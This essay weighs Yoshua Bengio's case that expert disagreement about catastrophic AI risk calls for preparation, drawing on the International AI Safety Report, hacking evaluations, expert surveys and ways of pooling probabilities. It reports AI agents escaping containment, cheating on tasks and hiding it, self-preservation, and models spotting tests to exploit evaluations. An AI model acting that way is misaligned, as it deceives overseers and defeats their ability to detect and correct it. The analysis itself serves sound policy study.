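# Expert disagreement about catastrophic AI risk as a reason to prepare

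## What Bengio argues and what the report says

Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, up to human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, holds that this disagreement is itself a reason for governments to prepare. He is no outsider to the field. As the World Economic Forum notes in a podcast interview, Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. His argument, gathered from several essays and put in order, runs as follows:

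1. Informed experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a policymaker cannot treat the risk as negligible.
2. The harm could be vast and irreversible.
3. It could arrive faster than institutions can respond.
4. Some useful measures cost little compared with the expected harm they would avert (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability).

Therefore governments should prepare now.

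Preparation means measures that improve knowledge or readiness without stopping AI development, such as testing, disclosure, incident reporting and emergency plans. Restraint means measures that delay, limit or forbid the development or release of AI systems. The premises as worded support preparation. Bengio has often asked for restraint as well, and more insistently over the years.

### The report and its mandate

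Bengio also chairs the group of experts whose findings provide much of the evidence for the argument. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and agreed to support an international scientific report on AI safety. Bengio (2024), in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, says the UN's climate panel inspired the report. He adds that it makes no policy recommendations, "as requested".

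An interim version went to a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Bengio chaired the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which came out in January 2025, shortly before another summit in Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The British government ran part of the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

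The report only describes the evidence. It leaves policymakers to choose "the appropriate level of prudence and caution" toward risks that remain ambiguous. A disclaimer at the front states that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, Bengio, though it also gives him ultimate responsibility for the text. In the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the wording is "does not necessarily represent". Bengio signed one note as chair, about an OpenAI model whose striking test results arrived after the report was written. Even there, he called for urgent research into what the results meant for safety, but not for a law or treaty.

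The report covers general-purpose AI, which the experts define as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes a chatbot that drafts letters and writes software, but not a program that only plays Go. One danger they examine is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen passively, when people hand over decisions and stop checking them, but most of the debate concerns the active kind, in which a system itself undermines human control. Bengio's writing group says the likelihood of active loss of control depends on whether AI systems acquire the necessary abilities, such as deceiving their overseers, copying themselves or breaking into computers. It also depends on whether they would use those abilities, either because someone told them to or because they are misaligned, meaning inclined to act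 against the intentions of their developers and users.

The 2025 edition describes three expert positions on how likely loss of control is within the next several years. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. The passage gives no figures, including how many experts hold each view, so it shows that informed people disagree but not which view is most common. The experts agreed that AI systems at the time lacked the required abilities, but they disagreed about how far to extrapolate.

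The people who see a modest likelihood of catastrophe matter most to Bengio because they already reason as he does. They do not expect a catastrophe, but they still want governments to pay attention to the risk.

A year later Bengio and colleagues described the range a little differently. Some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible, because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find them likely enough to merit attention given their severity. Experts who simply expect loss of control no longer get a separate sentence, though it is hard to tell whether opinion had moved or the writers wanted a tidier summary. They also tightened the definition, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", and attributed the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems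 will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

Most parts of the argument are therefore already in the report, though often with a condition attached. Some of the experts give credence to outcomes as severe as human extinction, but the 2025 edition adds that loss of control need not be catastrophic. It gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It says that preparation becomes more valuable the faster a risk emerges, and that waiting for clear evidence might leave too little time if progress is extremely rapid and systems hide their misalignment. It also says that preparing could waste effort on something that never happens, and calls the choice between preparing and waiting the evidence dilemma. It does not conclude that governments should act now, or that the useful measures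 are cheap.

### Bengio in his own name

Bengio does conclude that expert disagreement is a reason to prepare. He came closest to the argument in its present form in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a dialogue between a sceptic and a worried respondent. He ends it by saying that "precisely because of our disagreements about the future of AI" society needs a course that takes all the possibilities into account. Earlier in the dialogue, the sceptic objects that extinction scenarios are so uncertain that policy should ignore them. Bengio answers that uncertain does not mean unlikely. If a scenario is broadly plausible and only its details are unclear, the sensible response is to work on the details. Dismissing it out of hand would confuse not knowing how something might happen with having evidence that it will not.

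The essay also contains a piece of arithmetic that makes the role of disagreement concrete. Bengio asks AI and policy experts to put probabilities on four statements, all on the assumption that regulation does not change. A: within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B: given A, someone will deliberately set such a system a goal with catastrophic consequences. C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect us. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

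P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C occurs, assuming they are independent. Since nobody knows the true values, Bengio proposes calculating the whole product from each expert's answers and averaging the results. In an invented example, one respondent answers 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which gives a risk of 9%. A second gives the same answers except for A, which she puts at 0.01, and her risk is about 0.2%. The average is 4.6%. The sceptic roughly halves her worried colleague's figure but cannot bring it close to zero. This illustrates the first premise, but it depends on the choice to average, which needs its own defence.

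The sceptic objects that nobody can regulate a machine that does not exist yet, and asks whether anyone could have written aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio replies that society and governments adapt slowly, and that monitoring, capability evaluation, reporting requirements, auditing and licensing suit any dangerous technology, whatever its eventual form. All of these except licensing are preparation. Of the four premises, Bengio argues the one about cost least. Even this reply, the closest he comes to it, shows only that useful measures are available in advance. He does not estimate their cost, and the same essay calls for a major investment in research.

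In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio asks how rational colleagues with similar values can disagree so much about these risks, and offers his own history as part of the answer. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, on the danger of AI whose goals conflict with ours, and had followed its reasoning, but it did not affect his work. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He thinks researchers find it painful to suspect that their life's work is destructive, so they look for reassuring arguments.

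Bengio applies this kind of explanation to both camps and to himself, though it can be used to dismiss any opponent. As a remedy, he recommends giving weight to every view that is consistent with facts and logic. Announcing certain doom and ridiculing the worry as science fiction both fail that standard.

Bengio argues that caution means different things in science and in decision-making, a point he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Scientists should not make claims they cannot support, but decision-makers have to act under uncertainty, so for them caution may mean taking precautions against something unproven. Bengio illustrates this with the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and, by Szilard's account, thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard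 thought it was to treat the reaction as certain and prepare fully for it, so the two could have disagreed about what to do even if they had agreed on the 10%.

Szilard's caution is easy to defend in hindsight because the chain reaction worked. A fairer test is a case where the feared outcome never happened, and Bengio's FAQ includes one. The first atomic bomb test went ahead in 1945 although some had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. It did not, but Bengio still cites the decision as an example of people taking excessive risks, so he judges decision-makers by what they knew at the time, not by how things turned out. A more serious problem with the comparison is that physicists could settle the chain reaction question by experiment within a few years, whereas Bengio concedes that AI researchers have no past experience with machines more intelligent than people from which to learn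 what is safe.

By 2024 Bengio was chairing the report and had debated the subject many times with LeCun, whom he calls a friend and whose views on some of these issues are very different from his. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answers about a dozen objections, most of them with the same general argument. Because no one can demonstrate a method for controlling even current advanced systems, and because the stakes are extreme, he wants "very strong evidence" before anyone decides that there is no cause for worry. He adds that legislation, regulators and treaties take years if not decades to set up, while no one knows when human-level AI will arrive. He also argues that a measure is worth having even if it only lowers the probability of catastrophe.

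Shifting the burden of proof works against anyone who says the risk is zero. It works much less well against a critic who accepts that there is a small risk but doubts that a particular law would reduce it. In places Bengio goes further, appealing to the precautionary principle and suggesting that it may be worth slowing down and finding the cure for cancer a bit later. That delay would harm people, and disagreement among experts does not by itself show that it would be justified.

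### From uncertainty to incidents

Since then Bengio has argued less from uncertainty and more from what AI systems have done. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, and wrote that it was a response to evidence of deception, cheating, hacking and self-preservation in the leading models (Fortune, 2025). In a February 2026 interview for the launch of the report's second edition, he said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He still kept his roles as researcher and chair separate, and told the interviewer as a researcher that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest.

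By September he was saying that humanity is "losing control" of the technology and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to AFP's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he began by describing incidents from the preceding months in which AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He said many independent experts had validated these accounts. He mentioned uncertainty, the main subject of the 2023 essays, in only one clause, where he said the future "remains uncertain and debated".

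The incidents strengthen Bengio's case where it was weakest. In 2025, the evidence on whether AI systems would use their abilities to undermine human control came largely from theory, laboratory studies and fairly minor misbehaviour. Agents that break out and cover their tracks are much more direct evidence. The incidents are still some way short of loss of control as the report defines it, which requires that regaining control be nearly or wholly impossible, because people found out what the agents had done and could describe it to the Security Council. Someone can accept every incident on Bengio's list and still doubt that loss of control will follow.

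Some of Bengio's colleagues have reservations, at least about the tone. Bengio co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI. Mila explains that the panel's first report also leaves out policy recommendations, so that the panel can keep strictly to evidence and avoid becoming politicized. The day before his speech, AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quoted panel member Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't. Her objection is to alarm more than to preparation, and Bengio had asked for much the same research in 2023.

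Bengio has asked for more as the evidence has grown. Some of his requests, such as incident reporting and a shared definition of an AI incident, are preparation. But he also told the Council that developers should have to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, and that governments should license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, partly agreed at the same meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Requiring proof of safety is restraint, and it could delay a useful system for as long as the proof is missing. Such a requirement is justified only if the incidents are as ominous as Bengio thinks, or if there is a stronger principle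 of caution than expert disagreement supplies. The premise that some measures impose little burden is not enough to justify it.

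## The evidence dilemma: the costs of waiting and of acting early

Bengio's argument depends on timing. Governments could let experts settle their disagreement first if institutions could always respond once a danger became clear, but they may not be able to. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, to which Bengio contributed, describes this as an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence. If they act early, their measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait for more evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could even make the harm impossible to mitigate. For loss of control, the work that might then start too late includes technical safety research and building governments' ability to evaluate and govern AI.

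Bengio and colleagues restated the dilemma in 2026. They attributed it to AI systems improving quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. They also described worse consequences of acting early. A premature measure might do harm or become entrenched although it does not work, whereas in the first edition it might only be useless. They described the consequences of waiting much as before, so they conceded a little more to critics of early regulation.

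David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a version of this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee why they would need to. By the time the bad effects are plain, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's version, a society can usually still regain control if it accepts the expense. The report allows for irreversible harm, which is a stronger reason to act early, but only where such harm is a real possibility.

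### Warning time and lead time

How dangerous it is to wait depends on two quantities. Warning time is the time between the first convincing evidence of a risk and the harm itself. Lead time is the time needed to put an effective response in place. Take an invented case with a warning time of 12 months and a lead time of 36. A government that starts work on the day the evidence appears will finish 24 months after the harm begins. If it has already done 24 months of the work, only 12 remain, and it finishes just in time. In general,

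exposure = lead time − warning time − work done beforehand,

or zero if the result is negative.

The early work is worth having here even though nobody knew the harm was coming. But by the same formula, if the warning time turns out to be 40 months, the government could have waited and been just as safe. Early work also helps only if it fits the danger that arrives. A trained team of evaluators would help with almost any AI risk, but detailed rules for a system nobody has seen might not help at all, and they lengthen the lead time if legislators have to repeal them first.

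### Three recent cases

The 2025 edition gives students' use of AI to cheat as an example of a short warning time, because it went from negligible to widespread within a year. This risk did emerge suddenly, but it was mild. A university that misjudges it can see the cheating and bring back supervised exams the following year. After a catastrophe, it would be too late to use the evidence or correct the mistake.

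Hacking is a better test, because the possible harm is much larger and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, has been measuring how well models can do it. The institute tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges. By 1 December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one, Zero Energy, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

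Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

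The test conditions favoured the models. They ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be a harder target. Even so, the advance since April is large and surprised the people whose job is to track it. In September, Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Within three months the same model had beaten a hardened network in every completed run. The two tests used different targets, so neither refutes the other, but anyone who took the September result as the limit of the model's abilities was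 soon wrong.

The tests on the strong network came about seven months after the first success against the weak one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, and large organisations often need longer than seven months to replace old systems. The case counts against waiting for proof of harm, but it also shows that useful evidence can arrive early, because this evidence came from a simulation before any comparable disaster had occurred.

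AI companies acted on the risk of biological weapons before they had proof. In 2025 several developers tested new models and could not rule out that these would help novices develop such weapons, so they added safeguards when they released the models. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

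This is evidence that those models did not give beginners a large advantage in the lab, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Suppose 4 of 76 people finish without AI and 8 of 77 finish with it. The success rate would have doubled, but the difference would not be statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. The trial also does not show how much AI would help people with more training, or how much newer models would help anyone.

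With hindsight, the safeguards probably prevented less harm than the companies feared. But the companies had to decide in 2025, and the trial came out in 2026, when the models it covered were no longer the newest. A developer that insisted on this kind of evidence before acting would keep acting too late. If adding the safeguards was a mistake, it did fairly little damage, since the companies could still release their models. Withholding the models because of the same doubt would have sacrificed much more.

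### How much proof to ask for

Legal scholars and AI researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should have before they legislate. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that good law follows experience and that legislators are far more likely to err by rushing than by waiting. Once a statute is in force, companies reorganise around it and a compliance industry emerges to defend it, so even a bad statute persists. Its effects can also spread beyond the state that adopted it. A California rule on furniture flammability became in effect a national standard, and the flame retardants that came with it harmed people's health in ways that were understood only later.

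Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the common law, in which judges apply old standards such as reasonable care to new facts, case by case. Where legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless renewed, and sunrise clauses, under which it takes effect only once regulators can enforce it. Case-by-case rulings are a good way to learn from frequent, survivable harms, but a court needs a plaintiff and learns only after the injury. They accept that novel, systemic risks may call for narrow, temporary statutes, but don't explain how a legislature would recognise such a risk in time. Their sunrise clause is also a reason to prepare, because someone has to build the regulators' expertise before the law can take effect.

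Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the greater danger is a standard of proof so high that it prevents anyone from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. They point out that researchers study what is easy to measure and that companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

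Demands for more evidence also suit people who profit from delay. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later split with the company, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

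Casper and colleagues chose these cases with hindsight, knowing the danger was real. By 1965 the tobacco industry was denying strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas much of the evidence that would settle the dispute about AI catastrophe does not exist yet. The history is a good reason to check who is asking for proof and what they stand to gain, but an honest critic may also ask for proof.

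More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because it produces the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a requirement to report incidents.

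Much of the remaining disagreement is about cost. Casper and colleagues say that registering a model would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork, a downside they consider practically negligible, and they note that leading developers have already promised to take the more demanding measures on the list. Dickinson and Frazier cite the environmental impact statements that US law requires, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each and whose benefits the government has hardly measured. Even $2 million is small beside the hundreds of millions that Bengio and colleagues say it costs to develop a leading AI system from scratch, though it would hurt a small company. But these figures are for environmental studies, and neither side puts a price on an actual AI measure. Bengio's premise that useful preparation is cheap is therefore plausible but not well documented.

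Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. Her conclusion follows if catastrophe is reasonably likely and the regulation would help prevent it, but critics of early regulation usually doubt one or the other.

The advocates of evidence-based policy are closer to Casper and colleagues than their argument suggests. In a 2024 essay, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". By July 2025, Bommasani and many of the same researchers saw expert disagreement as a reason for governments to generate evidence faster, through testing, disclosure and monitoring. This supports the part of Bengio's conclusion that disagreement is a reason to put resources into finding out who is right, whichever side one starts on. Preparing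 for the worst before we know the answer requires a further argument.

### Measures that soften the dilemma

Testing before release makes waiting less risky, because it can reveal a danger before the public has access to the model. But the warning may be short. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it roughly a week later. Test results are also becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

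Disclosure and incident reporting reduce the risks of both waiting and acting early. When companies share their test results, governments can learn of a real danger sooner and are less likely to legislate against an imaginary one. Incident reports add evidence of what happens when people use the systems, provided everyone counts the same things as incidents, which is why Bengio asked the Security Council for a shared definition. These reports are most useful for harms that start small, because a catastrophe with no smaller version beforehand would produce no reports in time.

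An if-then commitment settles in advance what a company or government will do if a model turns out to have a certain ability. People who disagree about when that will happen can still agree on the response, and they can put off the most burdensome measures until a test detects the ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets such thresholds. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for its forthcoming Astra model. The institute's December results support a Critical rating for both Astra models, so the early caution looks justified. The biological safeguards were also adopted because tests could not rule out a danger, but later evidence gives them less support.

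The weak point is that the company sets the threshold and judges whether its own model has crossed it. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues say most risk management is still voluntary.

A commitment is also worth little if nobody can carry it out. The Institute for Law and AI (2026) proposes "radical optionality", in which governments build the capacity to respond to AI risks while leaving open how they will use it. In the invented case above, this capacity would be built beforehand, which helps reduce the cost of waiting without tying anyone to rules they may regret. It still costs money if the danger never comes, and a government could use new powers for purposes nobody intended.

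Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations change. If they are right, society has more time to adapt than Bengio fears. Resilience helps most by making early action less likely to be wasted. Stronger defences for critical infrastructure, for example, are worth having even if AI never attacks it, so people who find loss of control implausible can support them too. Resilience offers much less protection against a disaster from which nobody recovers.

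Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that several fundamental disputes about AI will stay open until it is too late to change course. In an earlier podcast interview with Tom Reed, in June, he said he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, tests on today's models may reveal little about the systems that matter most, and governments could have almost no warning time however much they spend on evaluation.

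The cyber tests are a partial answer to Irving, because evaluators did watch that ability grow before it caused a catastrophe. But testers can measure hacking by giving a model a network to attack. Irving also worries about AI systems' motivations, and evaluators would get no such warning from a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

Irving concludes that AI development should pause now. His objection supports preparation more directly than it supports a pause. If the warning may come too late to use, people may have only their earlier preparations to rely on, which is a strong reason to prepare whether or not anyone pauses. A pause has to last until something justifies ending it, and if the disputes are as hard to settle as Irving thinks, it is unclear what would. A pause could give researchers time to find safety methods they can trust. Whether that would be worth the benefits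 people would go without in the meantime depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and Irving does not claim that his own estimate of about 50% is precise.

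## What disagreement implies about the size of the risk

The first premise of Bengio's argument is that policymakers cannot treat the risk of catastrophe as negligible while informed experts disagree about it. He defends this premise as a matter of humility, advising people to give weight to every view consistent with facts and logic, including those they reject. He calls this "the Bayesian approach of aggregating all the views". A Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to every hypothesis that remains possible, then averages their predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Bengio compares people who overcommit to one view with machine-learning models that fit the same data but disagree strongly wherever the data leave room for doubt.

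Someone who reasons this way will put the risk somewhere between the lowest and highest expert estimates. The exact figure depends on how they combine the estimates into a single number, called a pooled probability, and the choice of method can determine whether a measure is worth its cost.

### Two ways to pool

If half the experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half put it at 10%, the simple average is 5.05%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The two camps' odds are 0.001/0.999 and 0.1/0.9. The square root of their product is about 0.0105, which converts back to a probability of about 1.04%.

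Suppose the catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a measure that costs the equivalent of 1 unit would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is p, the measure averts 0.1 × p × 1,000 = 100p units of expected harm, so it breaks even when p is 1%. Using the simple average, it averts 5.05 units and is clearly worth buying. The geometric mean gives 1.04 units, barely more than the measure costs, and the sceptics' figure alone gives 0.1, too little to justify buying it.

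The simple average suits a policymaker who thinks one camp is right but has no idea which. If one camp says 10% and the other says 0.1%, giving each a half chance of being right makes the risk 5.05%. Bengio used this rule in his FAQ, and it is the closest to what he means by humility. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks all the experts are guessing at the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Both rules have the weakness that a few experts can strongly affect the result. If one expert in ten says 10% and the rest say zero, the simple average is still 1%. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are.

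A policymaker can be humble and still, like a Bayesian, give more weight to whichever view has explained the evidence better. With a weighted average, the measure in the example breaks even when the worried camp gets one eleventh of the weight, so a policymaker could think the sceptics almost ten times as likely to be right and still buy it. With the geometric mean, the worried camp needs about 49% of the weight. This holds only if the measure removes as much risk as claimed. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even risk would rise to 2%, and the measure would not be worth buying under the geometric mean.

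### When a reassuring argument is wrong

A sceptic may answer that she has an argument for her low figure and sees no reason to average it with other people's guesses. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a good argument leaves some risk over. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability is

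P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Flaws are at least that common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones.

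Suppose someone is 90% confident in an argument that the risk from AI is zero, and would put the risk at 5% if the argument failed. Her overall estimate should be 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. That is well above zero but below the 1% at which the measure in the example breaks even. Her confidence would have to drop to 80% before she should buy it. A sceptic who accepts Ord and colleagues' point therefore cannot be certain that AI is safe, but she can still turn down a particular measure. If her 0.1% estimate already allows for the chance that she is wrong, she has no need to raise it again.

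The correction also lowers very high estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99% and that LeCun considers it effectively zero. Both should allow for a flaw in their reasoning, which would bring their estimates a little closer together.

### What the surveys measured

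In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio relies on a survey finding that the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the autumn of 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. Each participant answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

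| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Respondents probably rated it higher because naming a specific danger made it easier to imagine. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Bengio quotes the median, but the averaging rule in his FAQ would give 16.2%.

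Some newspapers reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and Scientific American criticised the coverage in an article headed *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, concedes in its *FAQ* on the survey that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability respondents had in mind.

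Optimism and concern overlapped in the answers. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. This is good evidence for Bengio's premise, since many people who expect things to go well still see a risk worth worrying about.

The survey is now three years old. A 2024 edition had 1,580 respondents, and the subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey from this November in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only about 35% thought slower progress would be best,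 and 38% wanted it faster. Researchers may have grown more worried, but these were different surveys with different questions.

Estimates of catastrophic risk are higher when less damage counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in several rounds and could revise their views after seeing the group's. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is far less than a pandemic or a nuclear war could cause. Although the experts disagreed about a good deal, on the whole they expected precautions to help. When they assumed that people would take pragmatic steps to reduce the risks, the number above 10% fell from 18 to 5, which supports Bengio's case for preparing better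 than the first result does.

### Why the experts disagree

Field asked whether sceptics know less about the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is a sensible position.

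The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing the idea and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one explains about 5% of the variation in the other. Even that correlation may arise partly because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Respondents' views hardly changed after Field gave each of them one of several short articles on AI, most of which argued for concern. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning, so either side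 could attribute the other's view to a lack of knowledge.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists, including pairs who had never met. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defences to improve with it, as they have with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy argues that there is no second chance after an extinction.

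Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people often leave their values unsaid, though Koçak and colleagues tried to recover unstated premises too. If they are right, pooling the experts' probabilities at least makes sense, because the experts are estimating the same thing. Averaging probabilities would not settle a dispute about whether extinction matters.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides would agree if they talked for long enough. In April and May 2023, the institute, which studies how people predict the future, brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and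 the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues describe the effort as having "yielded little convergence".

With equal weights, the simple average of these two figures is about 10% and the geometric mean is 1.7%, so the measure in the example would pass on both. But the weights are equal only because the organisers recruited equal numbers from each side.

Part of the gap was about timing. Even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). But a person can expect very capable AI soon and still doubt that it will kill anyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (mid-2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

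### Objections to the numbers

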